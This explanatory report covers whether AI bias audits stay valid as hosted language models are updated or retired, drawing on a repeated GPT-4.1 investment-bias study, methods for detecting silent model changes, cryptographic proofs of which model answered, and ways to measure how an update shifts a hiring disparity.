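Facchini tested whether a bias audit's findings would still hold for the same model a year later. The test resembles the paired hiring test, with start-up founders in place of job applicants. A model reads a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a short profile of the founder, then decides whether to invest and how much, in euros. The profiles differ only in the founder's name, matching pronouns, and university.

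Facchini used 36 names, three for women and three for men in each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua. For comparison, Facchini chose a less prestigious university in each of the same countries: Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each name appeared with each university, and because a model's answers vary, Facchini sent every combination 25 times:

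36 names × 6 universities × 25 repetitions = 5,400 calls

This is one run of one model on one pitch. Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. On 18 and 19 October 2026, Facchini again tested six models, this time on the original pitch and five more. The study took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

Facchini mainly tracked the elite-education premium, the extra money a model gives to founders from elite universities. Facchini doesn't call it unfair, since an investor might have economic reasons to prefer such founders. The premium was large and appeared in every model, which made changes easier to detect.

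The names came from GPT-4o, and Facchini didn't check whether people would associate them with the intended groups. Facchini also called the models without a system prompt, so the results describe how they behave on their own rather than in an investment fund's product.

By September 2026, Facchini could repeat the test on only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, under the dated name `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. Google had shut down `gemini-2.0-flash` and Mistral had retired `mistral-large-2411`. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used.

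### The same snapshot a year later

In Facchini's Study 1, GPT-4.1 received byte-identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. It invested in every founder both times, so only the amounts could differ.

Facchini reports each gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts are spread. In 2025 founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average, and the standard deviation was roughly €36,000:

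d = 16,950 / 36,000 ≈ 0.47

A year later the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37 (0.2 is conventionally considered small). If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would have received more than a randomly chosen non-elite founder about 63% of the time in 2025 and 60% in 2026.

The table gives d for all nine of the comparisons that Facchini made. A negative number means that the first group received less.

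| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese and White American names | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish and White American names | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx and White American names | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
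| Roma and White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese and US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British and US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Within the year, the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank by more than half and the premium for French names disappeared. The premiums for the other four groups of names also fell. Facchini compared all five groups with the same six White American names, so the five declines aren't independent evidence. GPT-4.1 may simply have become more generous to founders with those six names.

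A joint test of all nine comparisons gave p = 0.005, meaning that if nothing had changed, differences at least this large would turn up in about one of every 200 such studies. This is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but it doesn't show which comparisons changed.

The evidence for each separate change is weaker. If each call counts as a separate observation, the falls in the elite premium and the French premium are both statistically significant. But a model can respond unusually to particular names, and each group has only six names. Facchini's strictest analysis therefore treated names rather than calls as the independent observations, and corrected for making nine comparisons. None of the nine was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The corrected p-value was 0.131 for the French premium and 0.585 for the elite premium.

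An auditor who reran the test with the same names would very probably report a different figure for the French names. It is less certain that GPT-4.1 now treats French founders in general differently. Facchini could also rule out a change of 0.2 or more in the elite premium, so a 2025 report that GPT-4.1 clearly favoured elite founders would still have been right in 2026.

In 2025 Facchini's software didn't store the name of the model that answered. Billing records support the identity of three of the four models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back far enough to check the fourth, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 probably gave the 2025 answers attributed to it, but the only evidence is the program that requested it.

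### The repeat after five weeks

Two runs of the same model can differ by chance, so a change over a year is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much results normally vary. The October 2026 run, five weeks after the September test, gives some indication. GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.38, compared with 0.37 in September, and none of the nine comparisons had changed detectably.

For the elite premium, French names, Han Chinese names and British universities, the change over the year was at least four times as large as the change over five weeks. For women, Latinx names and Kurdish names, the two changes were closer in size, so the yearly changes could be ordinary variation.

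A single repeat gives only a rough idea of how much change is normal. The yearly change in the elite premium was about ten times the five-week change, but only because the five-week change happened to be about 0.01. If it had been 0.03, still a small change, the ratio would have been about three.

Over the same five weeks, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, while the model name in its responses stayed the same. In October, the first fifth of the model's run took 48 minutes and the remaining four-fifths took 18, so Anthropic may have changed how it served the model partway through. Facchini couldn't tell whether the rise was a lasting change or noise.

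### What providers promise

On 29 October 2026 Facchini went through the public documents of six companies (the five model providers and Together AI) to find out what they promise about changes. Facchini classified 43 passages with a language model's help and checked each against its source, but no second person did so independently. The table compares the minimum notice each company promises before it retires a generally available model with what it did for the models in the study.

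| Company | Promised notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for `mistral-large-2411` |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1 removed; notice unknown |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for `gemini-2.0-flash` |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in only two cases, and both companies gave less than they had promised. OpenAI promises six months, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason. OpenAI did give the full six months for GPT-5. New York City accepts a bias audit for a year, so even six months' notice covers only half that time.

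Retirement is the change customers are least likely to miss. According to Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, requests to a retired model fail with an error message. A redirect to another model is much easier to overlook because the software keeps working. Mistral rules out silent updates to its generally available models but allows them for experimental and preview models. It also warns that customers who use an alias may get silent updates.

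Changes in how a provider serves an unchanged model are even harder to trace. Anthropic's July redeployment of Fable 5 is unusual because outsiders know when it happened, that it added a new filter, and that the weights stayed the same. Facchini found no document showing that OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-4.1 between the two September tests, although OpenAI acknowledges making such changes a few times a year.

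None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a model will stay stable or that the company will announce changes to it, and all of them let the company change or discontinue the service. Google may discontinue any API without liability. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice, but in documentation it can edit rather than in its commercial terms. Customers generally have the right to leave, but an employer that leaves after an unannounced change has to find another model, which the January audit doesn't cover either.

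Facchini looked only at public documents, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms in private. OpenAI, for instance, sometimes sells developers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown date.

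## Detecting that a model has changed

Providers don't always announce changes, so an auditor has to look for them from outside. A hosted model can give two different answers to the same request within a minute, even when nobody has changed anything, so the auditor can't detect a change by sending the same request on two dates and comparing the answers.

Much of this variation is deliberate. A model computes a probability for every next token (a word or part of a word), and at any temperature above zero the software draws one at random. At a temperature of zero it should always take the most probable token, but some variation remains. Servers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can slightly change the total. On most machines (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001,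 while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference that small can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

An auditor needs many answers from each date to run a two-sample test, which checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. The auditor chooses the rate of false alarms in advance, usually 5% or 1%. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change, rises with the size of the change and the number of answers.

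### Comparing the text of the answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test for language models. They gave each model 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue, collected about ten continuations of each, and counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token. If nothing has changed, a January answer and a March answer should agree about as often as two answers from the same month. Suppose two January answers agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two March answers, but a January answer and a March answer agree at only 9. The test statistic is:

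12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6

It would be close to zero for an unchanged model. The test had a median power of 77.4% against models the researchers had watermarked or quantized, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

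Nobody outside the company can download a closed model such as GPT-4.1, so an auditor has to compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. An auditor who kept only the percentages from January can't make that comparison in March.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduced each text to simple numbers, such as its word count or a score for emotional tone. They compared the numbers from two samples using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of a model's texts in January and 52% in March are shorter than 100 words, the gap at that length is 12 percentage points. Word count and tone distinguished five older OpenAI models well, while reading ease and the number of common verbs sometimes failed to. The method needs a lot of text, and even with 22,000 reviews, news stories and tweets in each sample,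 it missed a change in which 1% of the texts came from a second model.

In October 2026, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much cheaper test, in which a model is asked to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others even when told to choose at random, so 50 answers to each of five questions are enough to form a fingerprint. The researchers estimated the cost of these 250 requests for four models, and it ranged from $0.003 to $0.048. The fingerprints very clearly separated nearly all pairs of 16 current models, including models from the same family. Miao and colleagues designed the test to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model, but an auditor could use it to compare one service on two dates.

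### Log-probability tracking

All of these tests discard information, because the text shows which token the software drew but not how probable it was. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities, or log-probabilities, of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. Their test has four steps:

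1. On each date, send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token in reply, and save the log-probabilities.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's log-probability for each date.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

In symbols, with n tokens and averages a for January and b for March:

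S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose there are only two tokens, "It" and "The", and the auditor sends "x" four times on each date.

| Token and date | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It", January | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| "It", March | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| "The", January | −1.02 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
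| "The", March | −0.92 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.90 |

Both averages have moved by 0.10, so S = 0.10. The probability of "It" has fallen from about 61% to 55%, but "It" is still the most likely token. An auditor who saw only four words from each date would probably not notice the change.

To find out whether chance could explain an S of 0.10, the auditor uses a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the dates are just arbitrary labels on eight replies. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four, and the auditor can calculate S for each. Only the true division and its mirror image, with the two months swapped, give 0.10. None of the other 68 gives more than 0.07. The p-value is the share of divisions with an S at least as large as the real one:

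p = 2 / 70 ≈ 0.029

The p-value is below 0.05, so the auditor concludes that the service has changed. With ten replies from each date, there are 184,756 ways to divide the replies into two groups of ten, and a computer tries a random selection of them.

Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models, to compare methods. They fine-tuned some versions, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. The table gives accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The costs cover collecting one answer per prompt every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

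| Method | What the API must return | Requests per hour | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | 100 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 25 | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the costs differ by more than a thousandfold. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one extra conversation. All three methods did worse on LoRA, a popular and cheaper form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

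### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that gets similar sensitivity from text alone by choosing the right prompts. At a temperature of zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, and a small change to the model won't alter it. For a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break this tie.

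To find border inputs, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, although in theory they should almost never occur. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services the researchers tried. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later collects three more answers to each to check for a change.

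Three answers are few, which is why the method uses several prompts. If a prompt is still an even tie, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time by luck. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is:

(1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.1%

On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. That covers all 15 requests every hour, so it isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 for a single request. Model Equality Testing, which the researchers also ran at a temperature of zero, reached an AUC of 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

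B3IT has its own difficulties. The researchers could not find a border input for about a fifth of the 131 endpoints they searched. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so the auditor may have to search again after each change. Some reasoning models also hide their first tokens.

### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues ran log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. A monitor that tests so often needs a strict threshold. With a 5% rate of false alarms, a year of hourly tests on one unchanged endpoint would produce:

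0.05 × 8,760 = 438 false alarms

The researchers compared each day's replies with the previous day's and recorded a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. This is a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, based on the total monitoring time across endpoints.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. Customers might expect these models to be the most stable, since the original files don't change. But about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve open models, so most of the changes would have affected such models even if all endpoints were equally likely to change. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but their threshold was so strict that this doesn't rule out the small adjustments OpenAI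 acknowledges making.

When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes remain unconfirmed, though ordinary noise is unlikely to exceed the threshold of 12 standard deviations.

B3IT's field test was smaller. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using a few words of output each time, and found lasting changes at eight. One of these, an example of product drift, matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog for 29 January 2026, when the company began answering requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one.

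### What an alarm means

Some alarms are false. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured how often by setting up six services of their own, three of which secretly ran a different model from the one they advertised. Model Equality Testing flagged an honest service 4.67% of the time and missed a dishonest one 18.67% of the time. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider has swapped the model behind its hiring tool. After an alarm, the chance becomes:

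(0.10 × 0.813) / (0.10 × 0.813 + 0.90 × 0.047) ≈ 66%

A second test with fresh answers would settle most of the remaining doubt.

A true alarm shows that the distribution of answers has changed, but the cause may be trivial. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In the hourly study, one of the 37 changes probably came from the software that turns tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Miao and colleagues found that merely overriding a model's settings could set off their test.

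The employer can't learn from any of this whether the tool's racial disparity has changed. The most sensitive tests are the least informative, since they detect changes that are probably far too small to affect selection rates. Larger measured changes tend to matter more. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared versions of the same model on programming problems, the distance between their answers accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. But some versions that were far apart had almost the same accuracy, often because both were nearly always wrong, in different ways.

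The sensible response to an alarm is therefore to rerun the audit, starting with the 1,000 pairs of applications. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap, constant check that shows when a more thorough one is needed. It would work badly for a service that keeps changing. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor reported a change at nearly every check of one model on DeepInfra, but none for the same model on its developer's own service.

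### What a clean result leaves open

If the employer's test finds nothing, the 10% chance of a swap falls to about 2%. That figure applies to the kind of swap Zhang and colleagues staged, in which one whole model replaced another. Subtler changes are easier to miss. Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected most of the changes they tried at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

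A test also covers only the requests in it. The filter that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 targets cybersecurity requests, so a test that sends only the letter "x" every hour would presumably never trigger it. Methods that examine only the first token can't detect a setting that makes answers end sooner. In the hiring example, an auditor who sends probes straight to Google's API bypasses the vendor's system prompt, so the vendor could rewrite that prompt without affecting the test. Probes that look like job applications and go through the hiring tool would cover more of what matters to applicants, but would cost more.

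Providers can also interfere with these checks, deliberately or not. A dishonest provider could recognise the probes and send only those to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would, which is plausible for a large provider but less so for an anonymous reseller. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Whatever the reason, the change made one-token checks impossible through OpenRouter.

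### Proving which model answered

Providers could save auditors from having to infer changes from behaviour, most simply by including a version record in each response. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` was supposed to identify the configuration that produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. The dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes.

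Most of those codes presumably reflect routine differences between servers, but OpenAI doesn't publish what they mean, so an auditor can't tell which are harmless. But the codes for the `gpt-4o` alias overlapped heavily with those for its August 2024 snapshot and not at all with those for two other snapshots, which fits OpenAI's account of where the alias pointed. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API. A more useful record would have separate codes for the weights, filters and default settings, so that a new server didn't look like a new model.

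The auditor also has to trust the provider to keep an accurate version record. Hardware attestation would make that record harder to fake. The provider runs the model in a protected area of a chip, which measures the loaded software and weights and signs each answer with a key tied to that measurement. Any change to the measured software or weights produces a different attestation report, so the auditor can detect the change without seeing the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the auditor still has to trust the provider to set up the system honestly, and that the equipment for managing the keys doesn't yet exist at commercial scale.

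Cryptographic proofs require less trust. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents an audit protocol based on these proofs. The provider first publishes commitments, which are codes that tie it to specific training data and weights without disclosing them. It also proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then requests a calculation, such as a comparison between demographic groups, and the provider returns the result with a proof that it came from the committed model.

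This would link an audit finding to one exact set of weights, and anyone could later check the link in a fraction of a second. But producing the proofs is expensive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost at $108 for a copyright or demographic audit of a small image classifier. An audit that required training a film recommender twice, to see how different inputs would have changed its recommendations, cost $8,456. These models are much smaller than a modern language model. The protocol also discloses a model's architecture, which companies often keep secret.

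Proofs for language models have improved since then, but they are still slow. According to *Sable* (2026), earlier systems needed up to fifteen minutes per answer for models with 13 billion parameters. The January audit involved 2,000 applications, so proving every answer at that speed would take 500 hours. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a way to handle models with 70 billion parameters by proving only part of the calculation. The provider commits to the whole calculation before it learns which pieces it must prove. If it had faked a tenth of the pieces and had to prove 20 at random, it would escape detection about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a lighter scheme that adds 0.97% to the provider's computing time on Llama 2, a model from 2023.

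The rounding that makes answers vary is also a problem for proofs. A proof normally shows that a calculation has one exact result, but the same calculation on a busy server can give different results. A provider can instead prove the calculation for an integer version of its model, but customers may not be using that version. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove the calculation that actually runs, including any hidden prompts, and to show that only a small share of it falls outside a published tolerance.

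For now, proofs suit occasional audits better than constant monitoring. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, sampling for services that handle a continuous stream of requests, and protected hardware where the parties are willing to trust it. A hiring audit repeated once or twice a year would count as an audit on request. But the proof would cover only what the provider had committed to. Unless the vendor kept its own record of the system prompt and settings it adds, the employer still couldn't show that the tool used in December was the one the auditor tested in January.

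## Measuring what an update does to an audited disparity

When the model behind a hiring tool changes, simple arithmetic limits how far the racial disparity can have moved. Suppose the update changes the decision for at most a share *a* of one group's applicants and at most a share *b* of the other's. The first group's selection rate can then move by at most *a*, and only if every changed decision goes the same way. The other group's rate can move by at most *b*. Since the disparity is the difference between the two rates:

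change in disparity ≤ a + b

Take a tool that selects 40% of White applicants and 36% of Black applicants, and an update that changes up to 2% of the decisions about White applicants and up to 4% of those about Black applicants. In the worst case, all the changed decisions help White applicants and hurt Black ones:

| | Before the update | Worst case after it |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 40% | 42% |
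| Black applicants selected | 36% | 32% |
| Disparity | 4 points | 10 points |
| Ratio of the rates | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The tool passed the four-fifths rule before the update and fails it afterwards, but 97% of its decisions are unchanged if the two groups are the same size. A vendor's assurance to the employer that the new model "agrees with the old one 97% of the time" therefore does not rule out a serious change.

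To find *a* and *b*, someone has to run both models on the same applications, because these shares count individual decisions. Selection totals aren't enough, since two models could each select 40% of applicants without choosing anyone in common, and 80% of the decisions would then differ. If the old model's total comes from January's applicants and the new model's from June's, a difference could also be due to the applicants. Both models have to be available at once. A vendor using `gemini-2.0-flash` had to make the comparison before Google shut that model down on 1 June, or rely on saved answers. It would also help to run the old model twice on the same applications, to see how often its decisions change between runs.

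An auditor who has run both models on the same applications and knows each applicant's group can simply calculate the new disparity. The bound is more useful when the groups are unknown, as they often are for real applicants. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, prove a version for this case, which divides the overall share of changed decisions by the smaller group's share of the applicants. If 2% of all decisions changed and the smaller group makes up 20% of applicants, the disparity can have moved by at most:

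0.02 / 0.20 = 10 points

This would happen only if every changed decision concerned someone in the smaller group and all the changes went the same way.

### How many decisions real changes affect

Running the same model differently can change some of its decisions. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, had a language model with 4 billion parameters classify 204,204 public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. Slightly less precise arithmetic changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. Serving the model in FP8, a cheaper format that also stores the weights less precisely, changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8%. The share was highest for hospital readmissions, at 4.1%. None of these changes affected whether a model passed the four-fifths rule.

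A larger model, with 24 billion parameters, changed more on one task. When it predicted from census records who had a job, switching to FP8 raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below Zhang and Chu's 5-point tolerance. But when they made both versions select the same number of people, the FP8 version's gap was 5.4 points, which exceeded the tolerance. Most of the apparent improvement came from selecting more people.

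That case also shows that the bound can be much larger than the actual change in the gap. At least 9.7% of the decisions must have changed. If the changes were spread evenly between men and women, *a* + *b* would be at least 19 points, but the gap moved by only 1.5 points because the update raised both groups' selection rates.

Zhang and Chu propose that after a change to the hardware or serving software, an audit should stand only if rerunning its records reproduces both the decisions and the verdicts. Requiring every decision to match would be too strict for a hosted tool whose answers vary from run to run. Requiring only the verdicts to match is more practical, though a verdict close to the threshold could still flip by chance.

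*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, 2026) found that repeatedly retraining clinical models on the same kinds of data changed predictions more for some sociodemographic groups than for others. Overall measures can miss this difference.

An update can also improve a model on average while making it much worse for one group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. They compared two replacements for an old model on the same patients. One was retrained on the same kinds of information, and the other also used laboratory results, which some patients didn't yet have three hours after arrival. Each new model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk.

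The model that used laboratory results caught more of the admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients without results, it caught only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for the plain retrain. At a second hospital the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Because the list had a fixed length, patients whose scores rose pushed others off it. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results undid most or all of the loss, with almost no downside.

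The loss appeared in every racial group that Siddappa and colleagues checked, so an audit that looked only at racial gaps could have missed it. Something similar could happen in hiring if a vendor added scores from an optional video interview. The auditor would need to compare applicants who have a score with those who don't, in addition to comparing Black and White applicants.

### Guarantees that survive an update

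All these comparisons require someone to test the new model. Yan and Zhang ask whether an audit's result can instead hold for models the company hasn't built yet. In their definition, the auditor knows what kind of model the company uses and chooses a set of questions to ask it. An audit meets this definition if its estimate of the disparity is accurate, to within a stated error, for every model of that kind that gives the same answers to those questions.

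Suppose a tool selects everyone whose test score reaches a cutoff. The auditor knows this rule but not the cutoff. The tool rejects an applicant with a score of 50 and accepts one with a score of 70, so the cutoff must lie between them. The auditor also knows how scores are distributed in each group, so they can calculate the disparity for every cutoff in that range. If the results all fall between 3 and 5 percentage points, the auditor can report 4 points, with an error of at most 1. If the vendor later moves the cutoff, the report stays accurate as long as the tool still rejects a score of 50 and accepts a score of 70.

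In symbols, μ(h) is the disparity of a model h, m is the auditor's estimate and ε is the permitted error. The guarantee is that

|μ(h) − m| ≤ ε

for every model h of the known kind that agrees with the audited answers.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this guarantee "effectively precludes meaningful model updates". The auditor may need about as many questions as it would take to reconstruct the model. In that case, a company that must keep all those answers the same ends up with nearly the same model. In the example, an auditor who wanted a much smaller error might have to narrow the range to scores of 61 and 62, which would leave the vendor almost no freedom to move the cutoff.

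Ajarra and Basu instead propose to preserve the disparity and let individual decisions change. The company gives the auditor a sample of cases with the old model's decisions and describes the class of models it wants to move to. For example, it might be replacing a simple formula with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The auditor then looks for models in the new class whose disparity is within ε of the old model's, or of the closest value the new class can reach. Ajarra and Basu call these models the "prospect class". Models in the prospect class can decide any individual case differently from the old model.

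Whether this is possible depends on the new class of models and on how much the auditor has to find. If the company is choosing from a finite list of models, an auditor with enough data can find one suitable model ("weak" auditing) or all of them ("strong" auditing). For an infinite class, weak auditing is possible if and only if a measure called the statistical parity (SP) dimension is finite. Statistical parity means equal selection rates.

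The SP dimension is related to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can divide into yes and no in every possible way. For straight lines on a plane it is three, because a line can separate three suitably placed points in all 2³ = 8 ways. If two of the points are men and one is a woman, those eight divisions produce only five different gaps between the groups' selection rates: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 percentage points. The SP dimension counts only these gaps, so it is never larger than the VC dimension. In principle, therefore, auditing a model's disparity takes less information than learning the model.

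Neither kind of auditing is possible for classes with an infinite VC dimension. Real neural networks avoid this problem in theory because they have a limited number of parameters, but the data required grows with the SP dimension. Finding every suitable model in an infinite class is harder still, and there Ajarra and Basu only estimate what share of the class is suitable by sampling models from it.

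Their experiments were small. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, on criminal justice or school performance data and considered replacing it with a random forest or a small neural network. With 1,000 cases, their estimates of the disparity were off by about 2.3 percentage points on the criminal justice data and 0.8 on the school data. They leave language models to future work.

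A hiring vendor chooses from a finite set of systems, though, such as the 15 combinations of three available models and five system prompts. The auditor could run 1,000 pairs of applications through each and keep the candidates whose disparity is close to January's. For a tool like the one in the opening example, that would measure each disparity to within about 2 percentage points. With 15 candidates, one might look suitable by luck, so the auditor should test the vendor's choice again on new pairs.

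Keeping the disparity the same is worthwhile only if it was acceptable to begin with. If the January audit found a gap of 9 points, the prospect class consists of models with a gap of about 9 points. An employer would presumably prefer a model outside that class with a gap of 2 points.

### Comparing old and new models on fresh cases

A re-audit after an update can directly measure how the disparity changed. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines a design in which the auditor keeps a frozen copy of the original model. In each reporting period, the frozen and updated models score the same new cases, which nobody has used for training or for deciding on updates. If the population changes, it changes for both models, so the difference between their results reflects the updates.

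Ceross and Zhu look at gaps in error rates, such as the share of qualified people whom a model accepts. To measure these, the auditor must know who was qualified, but employers rarely know that about people they rejected. The same comparison works for selection rates, which don't require this information.

The quantity they want to estimate, D, is the updated model's gap minus the frozen model's gap, averaged over the reporting periods. They ignore which group each gap favours. If the updated model has gaps of 6 and 3 points in two periods, and the frozen model has a gap of 4 in both, then:

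D = ((6 − 4) + (3 − 4)) / 2 = 0.5 points

A positive D means that updating made the average gap larger than it would have been if the company had kept the old model.

An audit that ignores the direction of the gap overstates the gap of a fair model. Even if the frozen model treats two groups identically, one group will do slightly better by chance in a finite sample. If the measured gap is 2 points in favour of men in one audit and 2 points in favour of women in another, the average is zero with signs but 2 without them. The audit overstates a large gap by much less, because chance rarely reverses the gap's direction.

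In Ceross and Zhu's example, the frozen model accepts 50% of qualified people in both groups. The updated model accepts 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the true gap rises by 5 percentage points. The table gives the average results for three sample sizes.

| Cases per period in the two groups | Frozen model's measured gap | Updated model's measured gap | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|
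| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 9.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 6.13 | 1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 5.04 | 3.05 |

Even with 2,500 qualified people in each period, the audit finds only about three-fifths of the true rise. Averaging over more periods of the same size doesn't correct this underestimate. Over ten periods, the estimates vary less than a third as much as over one, but they cluster around 3.05 instead of 5. Including more cases in each period does reduce the error.

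An auditor can avoid this bias by keeping the sign, as the January test did. But signed gaps can cancel out when averaged. A tool that favours men by 5 points one month and women by 5 the next has an average signed gap of zero.

### More verdicts and more mistakes

The auditor also has to decide whether an estimated change is large enough to report. Ceross and Zhu use a margin of 0.5 percentage points. They calculate a 95% interval around the estimate and report an increase if the whole interval is above +0.5, or a reduction if it is all below −0.5. If the interval lies entirely between those limits, they report a change within the margin. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

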